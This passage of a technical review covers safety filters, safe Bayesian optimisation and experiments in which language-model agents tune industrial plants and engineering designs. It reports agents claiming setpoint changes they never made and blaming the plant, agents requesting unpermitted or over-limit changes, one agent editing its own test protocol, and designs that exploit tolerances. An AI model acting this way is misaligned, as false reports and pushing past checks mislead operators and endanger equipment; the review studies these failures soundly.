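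The weakest assumption is that a suitable action always exists. Suppose the reaction releases so much heat that at 88 °C the temperature rises by 0.5 °C per minute even with the heating off and the cooling fully open. Then no permitted action satisfies the condition, and the guarantee no longer holds. An engineer could avoid this by choosing an h that accounts for the cooling limit, but Jäger and colleagues say that constructing such functions for nonlinear systems with limited actuators is an open problem. They also warn that a filter working near the boundary can switch on and off rapidly, which wears out valves.

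A predictive safety filter avoids the need to find h by planning ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the filter search for a sequence of N actions, u(0) to u(N−1), that minimises

‖u(0) − u_AI‖

subject to these conditions:

- the model predicts each state from the last, x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i))
- every state x(i) and action u(i) satisfies the constraints
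- the final state x(N) lies in a small set S where a known controller can keep the plant safe for ever

If the AI proposes full heating, the filter searches for a plan that starts with full heating and then brings the reactor safely into S, for example below 82 °C with the feed shut off. If such a plan exists, the filter applies full heating for one step and plans again. If not, and the closest safe plan begins with 60% heating, it applies 60%. When it cannot find a new plan, it follows the rest of the previous one, which ends with the plant in S. So if the model of the plant is perfect, one successful plan at the start is enough to keep the plant safe.

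For an imperfect model, the theorem gives a probability:

Pr(x(k) and u(k) satisfy the constraints at every step k) ≥ p.

The guarantee holds if, with probability p, the model's error never exceeds a sufficiently small bound, and if the plant can correct small deviations from a plan. The drawback is that the filter must plan within limits that become stricter further into the future.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180° without passing 185°. With their settings, the filter tightens the 185° limit to about 181° for predictions one step ahead and 118° for predictions nineteen steps ahead. With the filter on, learning to stand the pendulum upright took eight attempts and broke no constraints. Learning without the filter did break them. However, the theorem establishes only that a small enough error bound exists for each choice of stricter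 limits. The researchers chose the limits by running simulations, so the pendulum result rests partly on trial and error.

The assumption most likely to fail here is that the model is accurate. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem, whose constraints can be relaxed slightly so that it always has a solution, to steer the system back to states from which the ordinary filter works again. They demonstrated this in numerical examples. For a plant, this weakens the guarantee from never crossing a limit to returning after crossing it, which is acceptable for a comfort temperature but perhaps not for the pressure in a vessel.

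The model may come from machine learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) extends predictive filters to neural networks that give a spread of predictions instead of a single one. The approach could help where nobody has good equations for a plant, as long as the spread matches the size of the actual prediction errors. Ten years of data from normal operation give a network little basis for estimating its error during an upset that is not in the data.

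### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Sometimes engineers have no usable model but can run trials, for instance to tune a controller gain. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for such cases. SafeOpt searches for the parameter value x that gives the highest f(x), and every value it tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is here a fixed safety threshold. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a statistical model that predicts f(x), with a confidence interval, for every x, including untried values.

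SafeOpt also needs at least one value known to be safe, and a number L that bounds how fast f can change. It certifies a new value x′ as safe if some value x that it already considers safe satisfies

l(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h,

where l(x) is the lower end of the confidence interval at x. Among the certified values that might turn out best or might extend the safe range, it tries the one with the widest interval.

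Suppose f is the reactor's smallest margin below 90 °C during a standard disturbance, and it must never fall below 1.5 °C. The engineers believe that the margin changes by at most 2 °C per unit of gain. After a few trials, the interval for f at a gain of 2.0 runs from 2.6 to 3.4 °C. Since 2.6 − 2 × 0.55 = 1.5, SafeOpt certifies gains from 1.45 to 2.55. It next tries 2.5, where the interval is widest within that range. The result narrows the interval there to between 2.9 and 3.6 °C. Since 2.9 − 2 × 0.7 = 1.5, the safe range now extends to a gain of 3.2.

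A variant in the same paper also certifies any value whose own lower confidence bound is above the threshold. If the model gave an interval from 1.6 to 3.8 °C at a gain of 3.4, the variant would allow that gain, but the original rule would refuse it because 2.9 − 2 × 0.9 is only 1.1. The variant explores faster and depends less on L, and in practice it can run without L. Without L, it relies on the Gaussian process being right about untried gains.

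The theorem has two parts, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- f(x) ≥ h in every trial
- after enough trials, f at the value that SafeOpt recommends is within ε of f*, the best value that it can reach from the starting point through certified steps

A better gain on the far side of an unsafe gap stays out of reach, which is the intended behaviour.

The theorem requires wide confidence intervals. Each extends √β standard deviations on either side of the prediction, with β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ). Here B bounds how irregular f can be, t is the number of trials and γ measures how much the trials can reveal. With δ at 5%, ten trials and γ = 1, the second term alone makes √β about 211 (using natural logarithms). With intervals that wide, the method would certify very little. An engineer who uses two or three standard deviations gets a workable tuning method, but the theorem no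 longer covers it.

In a plant, the assumption most likely to fail is the known bound on how fast f changes. Near the gain at which a controller starts to oscillate, a small increase in gain can remove most of the margin. For example, if the margin is 3.2 °C at a gain of 2.5 and then falls by 5 °C per unit of gain instead of the assumed 2 °C, it is −0.3 °C at a gain of 3.2. SafeOpt has then certified a gain that takes the reactor over its limit.

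The proof also requires the bound B. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) examines the safety problems that arise because users have to assume B, and proposes an alternative, LoSBO, which needs only L for safety. This is an improvement for engineers, who can at least argue about L in physical units, such as degrees per unit of gain, whereas B has no such physical meaning. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) removes a different restriction by modelling performance and safety separately, so that a tuner can seek low energy use while keeping temperature and pressure within limits.

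Sui and colleagues also assume that a trial doesn't change the system. In a plant, a trial that overheats the catalyst changes the results of all later trials. That problem didn't arise in their own tests, which used film ratings and recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries. Even so, SafeOpt very occasionally recommended a film that scored below the threshold.

### Certified synthesis with a language model

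A language model can also write the mathematical problem and leave the answer to a solver, a program that finds a solution and produces evidence that anyone can check. *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, S2C. One language-model agent turns an engineer's request into numerical targets. A solver then calculates a controller, and simulations test it from 50 random starting states. If the controller misses a target, another agent revises the targets and the solver tries again, up to ten times.

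The plant model is linear, dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Ew, where w is a disturbance, and the controller is u = Kx. The solver looks for matrices P and Y and a number γ that satisfy two matrix inequalities. The simpler one is

AP + BY + (AP + BY)ᵀ + 2αP ≺ 0,

where P is positive definite and "≺ 0" means that the matrix on the left is negative definite. The controller is then K = YP⁻¹. This inequality guarantees that deviations die away at least as fast as e^(−αt). The second, larger inequality guarantees ‖T‖∞ < γ, where T describes how the disturbance affects the outputs that matter. The H-infinity norm ‖T‖∞ is the greatest factor by which the system can amplify a steady oscillation of any frequency. The matrices P and Y are the certificate, since anyone can put them back into the inequalities.

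S2C found a stabilising controller for all 14 benchmark problems, while a single run of the solver without the agents found one for 57% of them. The problems were small, with two to four state variables, and 12 of the 14 systems were already stable without a controller.

One of the unstable systems, NN1, shows how a valid certificate can differ from what the engineer wanted:

| Request | In the solver's problem | Final design |
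|---|---|---|
| Overshoot below 10%, high priority | Absent | 34.2% |
| Settling time of 16 s, within 2 s | Decay rate above 0.244 | 15.9 s in simulation |
| H-infinity norm below 20 | γ of at most 20 | Certified at 18 |
| Decay rate above 0.25 | Decay rate above 0.244 | 0.31 |

The engineer gave overshoot high priority in the request, but these inequalities cannot express it. The certificate is therefore correct but does not cover overshoot. After six rounds, GPT-5, the language model in this test, reported that the method could not meet the overshoot target, and one of its suggestions was to accept the design.

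The translation can also go wrong before the solver starts. The agent's instructions equate "fast" with a settling time of 2 to 3 seconds, which makes sense for a small motor but not for a chamber that takes hours to respond. When the solver finds no solution, the revising agent is instructed to loosen the disturbance target by 20 to 30%. An engineer who sees only "certified" may not know that the certificate applies to a weaker target than the original. S2C should show the final targets beside the first request, and a person should approve any difference.

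S2C assumes that actuators have no limits, which is the assumption a plant is most likely to break. The final NN1 controller multiplies one state variable by about −25, so a deviation of 4 units requires an action of about 100 in magnitude. If a valve can supply only 50, the certificate's equations no longer describe the system. Without control, a deviation in NN1 doubles about every 0.2 seconds, so a valve at its limit could soon be unable to bring the system back. Li and colleagues list actuator limits and uncertain plant parameters as future work.

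The paper's figures also give a reason to recheck certificates independently. The solver's problem required the first NN1 design to have a decay rate above 0.244, but the paper reports 0.21 and doesn't explain the discrepancy. An engineer can catch this kind of error by calculating the eigenvalues of A + BK, which takes one line in numerical software and doesn't rely on the language model or the solver.

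## Experiments in which AI proposes settings for a running process

A proof that a checker keeps a plant safe holds for any proposal, but engineers can't use it to predict how often an AI's proposals will break a limit or whether the plant will reach the state its operators want. To measure these, researchers have to connect an AI to a process. Most have used simulated plants, but a team at the Korea Institute of Energy Research let language-model agents change setpoints on a real one, the dry-room plant described in earlier sections.

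### Live runs on an air-handling plant

The institute built the plant with equipment manufacturers, and several research groups use it every day. *Narrow and Deep* reports 14 runs with two tasks, in which agents had write access through the plant's fixed checker.

In eight runs, the agent had to make the air leaving the chamber slightly damper, raising its dew point (the temperature at which moisture starts to condense) from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. It could change only the humidity setpoint, between 3% and 7%. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C using only the supply-air temperature setpoint, and any rise between 0.3 and 0.9 °C counted as reaching the target band.

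The researchers told the agent the goal but not which setpoint it was allowed to change, or by how much, so it had to learn these limits from the checker's refusals. A program prompted the agent to continue every ten minutes and restored the original setpoint at the end. A run ended when the agent reported that it had finished, when time ran out, when the checker refused five commands in a row, or when one of the plant's safety rules stopped it.

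The agents brought the plant into the band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs reached the band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command and stayed in it until the run ended. Four of the six temperature runs took 57 to 65 minutes. The other two started on weekdays, when other groups' experiments had left the chamber unusually warm. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes, so neither shows whether the agent could have reached the band.

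The tasks were modest, and an operator or a short program could probably have done them. On one night, an agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% when the dew point approached the top of the band. In the next run, another agent first tried to change the setpoint of the desiccant rotor, the wheel that dries the air. The checker rejected the change, and ten seconds later the agent raised the humidity setpoint to 6% and left it there. The study didn't compare the agents with operators or simple programs, so the 12 successes show that agents can do this job but not that they do it better than existing methods.

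### What a refusal means

The agents sent the checker 61 commands, and it refused 25 of them, or 41%.

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Setpoint not allowed in that run | 15 |
| Cumulative limit exceeded | 9 |
| Step too large | 1 |

Each refused command had broken a permission or a limit, but nobody tested what it would have done to the plant. Of the 15 commands that named the wrong setpoint, 11 would have changed the chilled water temperature. The plant's written guidance advises adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air, so a knowledgeable operator might have made the same change. The checker refused these commands because the researchers had allowed changes to only one setpoint per run.

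The experiment's design also raised the refusal rate, because an agent that doesn't know its permissions has to guess, and some guesses will be wrong. Excluding those 15 commands, the checker refused 10 of 46, or 22%.

In the temperature task, the researchers asked for a rise of 0.6 °C, but the cumulative limit allowed only about 0.5 °C. That was enough to reach the band, but an agent that aimed for the full 0.6 °C was likely to hit the limit on the way. One agent kept requesting more after it had used up its allowance, until five refusals in a row ended the run. A few persistent agents can therefore account for a large part of a refusal count.

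Researchers would get a more useful measurement by telling the agents their permissions in advance, counting the runs with a refusal as well as the refused commands, and simulating each refused command to find out whether it would have caused harm. They would also need to simulate the 36 accepted commands, since the Korean checker doesn't forecast their effect on the chamber.

Even so, the refusals show why the checker was needed. The agents generally tried to change any setpoint they could link to the goal from their knowledge of the plant, whether or not they had permission. With unrestricted write access, they would also have changed the settings for the chilled water, the rotor and the fan.

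### Changes that agents reported but never made

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In one temperature run, it issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values that it claimed to have read back from the controller. Twice it detected that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed this to the plant. An operator who relied on the agent's messages might have looked for a fault in the controller.

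The researchers also measured how many of the agents' factual claims had any support. Two language models compared each claim with the latest prompt and the output of any tools the agent had just called. For GLM-5.2, an openly available model with about 750 billion parameters, 24% to 68% of claims had no support, depending on the run. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which did only the dew-point task, the range was 4% to 19%.

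GLM-5.2 often described the plant without having called any tool to read data from it, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol took readings every time. An unsupported claim can still be true, since an agent might correctly repeat a reading from ten minutes earlier.

These percentages are less certain than the count of invented changes, which can be confirmed from the checker's log, because GPT-5.6 Sol was both a judge and a model under test, and the researchers settled the scoring rule while the runs were under way. But the two judges' results were very similar from run to run (correlation 0.98), so the gap between the models is probably real.

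In two of the GLM-5.2 runs, the researchers put current readings into every prompt and asked again whenever the agent answered without calling a tool. In these runs, 31% to 38% of the agent's claims were unsupported, compared with 47% to 59% in otherwise similar runs. The two runs were also shorter, which may explain part of the difference. Because about a third of the claims still had no support, anyone investigating an incident should start from the checker's log and verify the agent's account.

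### Retuning a simulated film line

Roll-to-roll factories unwind a long sheet of film, then print or coat it and wind it up again. If the tension is wrong, the film can wrinkle or tear. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents choose a controller for such a line and then adjust its gains.

Every proposed adjustment had to pass three numerical tests in a simulator:

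- the motors' torques, and the rates at which they change, stay within limits
- the line performs better than with the current gains, on a combined score for accuracy, overshoot and settling time
- the largest deviation from the target stays below a tolerance, even if the film and rollers differ somewhat from the model

The language model played no part in deciding the result. But because of the second test, the checker could reject gains that were safe but no better than the old ones, which is another reason not to assume that a rejected proposal was unsafe. The paper doesn't report how many proposals the checker rejected.

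In the first of two scenarios, the tension in a section of film had to jump from 20 to 44 newtons (N), and two rounds of adjustment cut the typical error from 2.36 to 1.04 N. In the second, the film sped up tenfold, and three rounds cut the error from 1.67 to 0.29 N. Model predictive control, a standard alternative, had errors of 1.62 N in the first scenario and 1.01 N in the second, although the paper reports no similar rounds of adjustment for it.

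The "real" line in the experiment was a second simulation with different properties, although the abstract mentions a "lab-scale R2R system". Li and colleagues leave tests on hardware to future work. They deliberately made the two simulations differ, by 8% to 50% depending on the property. The controller they first chose had an error of 0.38 N in the simulator used for design but 2.36 N in the simulation that stood in for the real line.

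That gap also affects the checker, which ran its tests in the less accurate simulator. Yet according to a caption in the paper, simulation "ensures zero unsafe deployments". This would be true only if the third test allowed for errors at least as large as the actual ones and the three tests covered everything that can go wrong on a film line.

### Recovering from faults in simulated plants

Vyas and colleagues used two simulated plants to test their simulation checks, described in an earlier section. One was a set of four mixing tanks with pumps and on-off valves, modelled on a laboratory rig in Hamburg. The other was a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket and three controllers, for feed flow, level and temperature. The researchers introduced a fault, told the agents what it was, and had them propose a way to keep the plant running. The agents proposed which pumps and valves to switch on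 in the tanks, and new setpoints for the reactor.

They ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models. The table shows the number of successful runs.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks: failed pump | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Tanks: clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Tanks: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: deposits that reduce cooling | 8 | 9 |
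| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

The tank results add up to 50 successes out of 50 for GPT-4.1-mini and 41 out of 50 for GPT-4o-mini. The paper gives totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60, which would fit if they include the ten fault-free runs done earlier with each model. On the reactor, the totals are 28 and 23 out of 30, respectively.

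If the model used up its five corrections without producing an acceptable proposal, a fixed fallback program took over, and the researchers counted the run as a failure even if the reactor kept working without overheating.

With the weakened pump in the tanks, GPT-4o-mini recovered in 44% of the runs in which the checker rejected a proposal. Five of the ten runs failed, which implies that nine runs had a rejection and the model recovered in four of them. With the stuck cooling valve, the checker rejected proposals in six runs, and GPT-4o-mini recovered in none of them. GPT-4.1-mini usually needed about two corrections for the same fault but succeeded every time. Feedback from a checker can evidently help a model correct a slip, but it did little for a model that had misunderstood the fault.

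In the experiment with the weakened pump, GPT-4o-mini always switched on every device the plan required, but it often also switched on the main pump, which the plan had ruled out. Of its 184 activations, 71 were unwanted. A checker that tested only for the required steps would have passed these proposals.

When deposits reduced the reactor's cooling, opening the cooling valve further no longer helped. In the run the paper shows in detail, the accepted proposal reduced the feed instead, so the reaction produced less heat. The plant stayed stable but made less product. The checker had no test for whether this trade-off was worthwhile, which depends on the product's value.

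Both models are small and well behind the best available in 2026, so their failure rates are probably higher than those of current models. But the task was easier than it would be in a factory, because the agents didn't have to diagnose the fault and the checker's simulation could reproduce it.

### Controlling small heaters in a laboratory

An earlier study from the same group at Imperial College London, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), did use hardware. It connected language models to two small electric heaters, with a fan blowing on one to imitate a fault. The models had to hold the heaters' average temperature at a target by setting each heater's power between 0 and 0.3 watts. The checks included whether a proposal would bring the average closer to the target and whether the power was in range.

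An ordinary feedback controller had a smaller average error than GPT-3.5, both on the real heaters (0.76 °C compared with 1.03 °C) and in a simulation of them (0.21 °C compared with 0.62 °C). Such controllers are well suited to this task.

The two settings differed more sharply in the number of refusals. On hardware, the checks sent proposals back 39 times for temperature and 20 times for power. In simulation, they sent the same model's proposals back 19 times for temperature and never for power. The paper does not give the total number of proposals in either setting.

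The paper offers an explanation for the extra refusals. The simulated heaters paused while the model computed a decision, but the real ones kept heating. A decision on hardware took 34 seconds on average and sometimes more than a minute, by which time the readings in the prompt no longer matched the heaters. This mismatch led to more corrections, which took more time. Most of these studies use simulations that pause the plant, so they may underestimate how often a checker will refuse proposals in practice.

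The same paper includes a planning test without a physical process. The researchers drew random maps of a plant's operating states and asked models for a permitted route from a faulty state to a normal one. The paper reports results for 200 maps, although its abstract mentions 180. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time within five corrections. A small LLaMA model did so on only 30% of the largest maps. Models often proposed the same route again after the software had rejected it and told them to avoid it, much as the agent in the Korean plant kept proposing changes beyond its allowance.

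Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that such agents should start as advisers in real plants before being trusted with direct control. Xia (2026) likewise lists the continued need for human intervention in safety-critical conditions as one limit of the approach in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis based on five studies.

### When the checker is a language model

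In most of these experiments, ordinary code accepted or rejected the proposals, but in the heater study a language model did this for heater power.

| Study | Equipment | What decided | Trials | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Narrow and Deep* | Dry-room air plant | Fixed code | 14 runs | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Film line | Numerical tests in a simulator | 2 scenarios | No |
| Vyas and colleagues | Mixing tanks and reactor | Simulation and fixed rules | 80 runs with faults per model | No |
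| Vyas and Mercangöz | Two small heaters | For power, a language model that passed on a tool's answer | 53 timed decisions on hardware, 148 in simulation | Yes |

In the heater study's power check, the language model was instructed to call a validation tool and answer "True" if the tool returned "True" and "False" otherwise. The model could only repeat or misreport the tool's result, so it added a possible source of error without making the check safer.

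The instructions were also inconsistent. One part had the model check that the heater output was between 0 and 30, with no unit, while other parts of the study gave the range as 0 to 0.3 watts. The 30 may have been a percentage, since the heaters' stated maximum was 1 watt. A programmer writing a conventional check would have had to choose one number and one unit, but a language model has to interpret the instruction each time and may not always interpret it the same way.

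A more serious weakness was that after a fixed number of attempts, the software applied the best action it had, even if no proposal had passed the checks. In the paper's general description of the method, a cautious fallback policy or a human operator should take over at this point, but the heater experiment didn't work that way. This hardly matters for a 0.3-watt heater, but in a reactor, an AI could get a forbidden setpoint applied by proposing it often enough.

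Language models were also poor substitutes for a simulation. In one comparison in the paper, a model forecast a temperature of 309.5 kelvin after 30 seconds, 3.3 kelvin above the 306.2 given by the heater's equations. The actual temperature had risen by only about half a degree since the third second. In other cases, models ignored heat losses or solved an equation in one large step when it needed many small ones. A checker that relied on such forecasts could reject harmless proposals and accept bad ones.

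A language model can still work alongside a checker. In the fault-recovery study, one could turn the checker's reasons for refusing a proposal into advice for the next attempt. Wrong advice might make the next proposal worse, but that proposal still had to pass the same fixed tests. The important question is whether an error by the language model can cause the plant to apply a proposal that the rules forbid.

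### Zero violations by construction

The fixed part of a system can also make its results look better than they are. *AI-Enabled Axiomatic Design for MES-Level Process Parameters Optimization* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) describes software that recommends temperatures, machine speeds and vibration levels for a factory. Chen and Cheng tested it on a public dataset of 10,000 samples, without connecting it to any machine.

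The software generates candidate settings and discards those with a speed outside the permitted range. Prediction models then estimate quality and energy use for the rest, and the software discards those with low predicted quality. It checks the remaining candidates against a database of equipment limits, safety thresholds and forbidden combinations, and rejects any that break a rule, however good their predicted performance. It then ranks the candidates that pass and recommends the top 20. A language model writes an explanation for each recommendation but does not influence the choice.

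Chen and Cheng found that none of the 20 recommended settings violated a hard constraint. When they ranked candidates by energy use and stability without first removing the forbidden ones, 17 of the top 20 violated one. A ranking based on which past states the dataset labelled as favourable also had 17 violations.

None of the 20 proposed settings broke a rule because the software removes every candidate that breaks one before it picks the 20. The count would be zero even if the prediction models were useless or the software picked at random. The result confirms that the filter works as programmed, which is worth testing, but it isn't evidence that the AI proposes better settings.

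The 17 violations show that, on this dataset, the settings that scored best for energy and stability were mostly ones that the rules forbid. A plant could not have relied on a good score to keep it within its limits.

The comparison can't show whether the rules were right, because the filter and the violation count used the same rules. An independent test would run the recommended settings on a machine, or in a simulation that the filter doesn't use, and measure quality, energy and wear. It would also be useful to know how much energy saving the plant loses by following the rules, and whether the filter rejects many safe settings.

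The researchers also found that the dataset's "favourable" label followed fixed thresholds on temperature, speed and vibration. A model that predicts the label accurately has therefore learned a simple rule, and may have learned very little about which conditions are good for a real production line.

### A drifting sensor in a timber kiln

A drifting sensor can cause a correctly working checker to approve a harmful proposal, as in the earlier example of an invented reactor. The Swedish research institute RISE tested this fault in a simulated sawmill, according to the trade magazine Elektroniktidningen. AI agents monitored a timber-drying kiln, diagnosed faults and requested changes within preset limits. The researchers then made a moisture sensor's readings drift gradually away from the true value.

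None of the tested models identified the fault. The false readings led to damaged timber in the simulation, and no alarm went off. If such a sensor reads too high, the obvious response is to keep drying wood that is already dry, which may not require any change outside the preset limits.

Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told the magazine that what an agent's tools let it see limits how good it can be, and what they let it do limits how dangerous it can be. The result is hard to interpret because the article doesn't say which readings the agents had. If they had only one moisture reading, even an expert might have missed the drift. If they also had the kiln's temperatures, air humidity and energy use, there may have been signs that they should have noticed. The article also doesn't name the models or give the number of trials or the size of the drift. The experiment is a warning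 about one kind of fault, but nobody can derive a failure rate from it.

In response, RISE is working on ways to give agents more context by attaching information to each measurement about what it is, where the sensor sits, which unit it uses and which values are reasonable. A temperature of 50 °C, for example, is normal in a timber kiln but could mean a serious fault in a cooling system. The work is part of a project called OTTO, which has 11.8 million Swedish kronor and runs until April 2029, according to *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, the project page of the funding agency Vinnova.

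The Korean study suggests that language models misread plant data less often when the prompt describes the plant in detail. Besides the live runs, the researchers tested four language models on nine situations from the plant's records. Each situation included something easy to misread, such as a humidity sensor whose label suggests the wrong location. When the models received only the names, units and quality flags of the measurements, they avoided the main misreading in about 60% of trials. When the prompt also included a detailed description of the plant, with known sensor faults and lessons from past incidents, they avoided it in about 80%.

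The improvement came mostly from situations that the description already explained. In three of these tasks, the share rose by 45 to 70 percentage points. In two fault diagnoses whose lessons were missing from the description, it changed by +13 and −3 points. The location of the information also mattered. When the models could look up the plant's operating journal through a search tool, they used the tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials.

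A good description should therefore help an agent deal with a sensor that engineers already know is unreliable, but it can't list one that began to drift last week. To detect that drift, the kiln would need another measurement to compare with the reading, such as one from a second moisture probe or the weight of the timber, and software that makes the comparison whether or not the agent requests it.

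## Experiments in which AI changes an engineering design

The agents in the Korean plant waited up to an hour to see the effect of a change, on equipment that other research groups also needed. An AI that works on a design can try a change in simulation, discard it and try another. Researchers usually arrange the work as a loop:

1. The AI sets values such as a width, a hole shape or a component size.
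2. Software rebuilds the design from those values and rejects impossible geometry.
3. A simulation calculates how the design behaves, for example how far it bends under load.
4. A scoring program compares the results with the requirements.
5. The AI reads the results and proposes new values.

The scoring program checks the designs in this loop. When the simulation budget runs out, the AI proposes the best design that passed. An engineer who reviews it sees the best-scoring of many designs, and the best score in a search tends to overstate how good the design is, for reasons explained below.

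### A stent with 1,650 adjustable values

In earlier studies that report the number, the language model could set between 2 and 25 values. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could set about 1,650 values in the computer-aided design (CAD) model of a magnesium stent. Some applied to the whole stent, such as the width of the struts and the length of their straight sections. Each of the others applied to a single crown. The stent had 60 crowns, and the agent could add up to six small bumps to the edges of each crown.

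Each simulation took about two hours, and the agent could run 14. After each round of one to three designs, it received the strain (how far the metal deforms relative to its size) in every crown and the margin to every limit. It could analyse the full results with its own Python programs and test the geometry of a design up to 60 times without using a simulation. It could not change the simulation, the limits or the scoring program.

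The aim was to lower the strain in the crowns, where damage to a stent begins. The score was the 90th percentile of the crown strains, a level that only six of the 60 crowns exceed. A design also had to meet these requirements:

- an inner diameter of at least 21.249 mm after expansion
- a loss of length of at most 1.3605 mm as the stent expands
- no more metal than the original, and a length of at most 41 mm
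- geometric rules, such as crown tips at least 0.57 mm wide

A design that crashed the software counted as a failure and still used up a simulation, so the agent gained nothing from crashes.

In the first round, the agent tried three designs, and each broke a limit. Longer legs cut the strain by 15% but left the stent too narrow. Wider crown tips with shorter legs increased the strain. New crown edges cut it by 24%, but the stent shortened by 1.44 mm. Later rounds combined the new edges with longer legs, and the thirteenth design met every limit with 32% less strain than the original. The run took 35 hours, and the calls to the language model cost about $19.

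The agent usually gave all crowns of one kind the same shape, so 27 to 40 numbers are enough to describe most of its designs. This made the search easier than one over 1,650 independent values. But nobody told the agent to group the crowns, and a person normally has to make that kind of simplification before a conventional optimiser can start.

The researchers also tested whether the agent used the simulation results or relied on what it already knew about stents. They replayed the run with the results swapped between crowns. After the first round, the agent made 18 predictions about which crowns would be most strained in its next designs, and 14 of them named a crown that was among the five worst in the false results. When it adjusted individual crowns just before the best design, it targeted those that were actually most strained if it had the real results, but not if it had the swapped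 ones. There were only two replays of each kind, too few for a statistical conclusion, but they suggest that a wrong simulation would mislead a design agent much as a drifting sensor misleads an agent in a plant.

For comparison, the researchers ran Tosca, a commercial shape optimiser, with the same number of simulations. It lowered the strain by 10% and then stopped improving it. Tosca moves points on the surface of the part and cannot lengthen the legs. When it started from a simple redesign that GPT-6 Astra had proposed in a single call, the final strain was 20% below that of the original design. The researchers acknowledge that an expert might get better results from Tosca with different settings. They ran the agent on the stent only twice, with one language model.

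Nobody has built the new stent. The researchers tested one earlier design in a fuller simulation, which took 39 hours and modelled the stent being squeezed onto its balloon and expanded, along with damage to the metal. The design had 25% less strain than the original in the two-hour simulation. In the fuller one, it had 14% less strain and 63% less damage at its worst spot. The agent had no access to the fuller simulation, so it could not have tuned the design to it. The two simulations used different magnesium alloys, so the fall from 25% to 14% isn't due only to error in the faster one.

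### Smaller problems and tighter comparisons

The same study includes two problems with fewer adjustable values. One is Tosca's own example, a plate with a hole whose shape is chosen to minimize peak stress under two loads. The other is a single crown with four adjustable values. The table shows how much each method lowered the stress or strain.

| | Crown | Plate | Stent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable values | 4 | Up to 26 | About 1,650 |
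| New designs per run | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Language-model agents | 10–22% in complete runs | 27–47% | 32% in the final run |
| Tosca | Not run | 36% | 10% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 9–15% | 27%, with two values | Not run |

Four language models each attempted the plate three times, and nine of the 12 runs beat Tosca. The agents' lead was less reliable on the crown, where a conventional search can cover all the values. Nine of 20 sessions used all their simulations. Ten ended early, mostly because they reached a spending cap, and gained at most 6%. In the remaining session, a second agent using the same language model reviewed the test and raised a false objection. The first agent accepted the objection, edited the protocol it was supposed to follow and left the study.

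The best result on the crown, 22.3% from Mistral Large 4, depended on a tolerance that let designs miss two of the limits by up to 0.001 mm. When the researchers applied the limits exactly, no design from that session improved on the original. The best design from Kimi K3.1 Pro kept its full 19.3%. Engineers add such tolerances to allow for small numerical errors, but a search will use them to find designs that score better by slightly missing the limits.

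The best stent design had a similarly thin margin. Its inner diameter was only 0.003 mm above the lower limit, and rebuilding and remeshing a design typically shifted that diameter by about 0.005 mm. A rebuilt version still passed, but the simulation doesn't account for manufacturing tolerances, so a real stent might fail.

The limit on shortening was even more sensitive to rebuilding, which changed the shortening by about 0.06 mm, twice the tolerance in the limit. The researchers therefore compared the agent with Tosca under a looser limit of 1.53 mm. The first-round design that shortened by 1.44 mm fails the original limit but passes the looser one, so an engineer who reads that a design is "valid" needs to know which limit it met.

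### A broader test from 2025

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks for language models in nine fields, including control systems, structures, robotics and chips. Each task has a written description, a reference design that meets every requirement, and a program that tests the model's answer, often by simulation. Many different controllers could hold a tank at the right temperature, for example, so the program measures how a controller performs instead of comparing it with the reference. A design can earn partial credit, but it passes only if it meets all the requirements.

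The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the time, and the older GPT-4o passed 16%. No model passed any of the five tasks on analogue chips. Results also varied between attempts. The most consistent model, OpenAI's o1, succeeded in all three attempts on 62% of the tasks it solved at least once.

These were single attempts without feedback. When the researchers gave o3 the test results and asked for an improved design, its pass rate reached almost 60% after ten rounds on a subset of 71 tasks. Some of that rise may come just from having more attempts. The analogue chip tasks still failed after ten rounds.

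Guo and colleagues also sorted the failures of three models by hand. Missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints made up 55% to 67% of the errors, and wrong arithmetic made up at most 9%. The models had often read a limit in the task and then produced a design that violated it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pass rates are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, but the types of error are still useful for deciding what a checker should test.

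### Choosing the search instead of the values

A language model can also leave the choice of values to a conventional optimiser. Guo, Li and colleagues, a separate team at Zhejiang University, built a system whose agents write the CAD model, run the simulation and set up an optimiser to adjust the dimensions (*A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models*, 2025).

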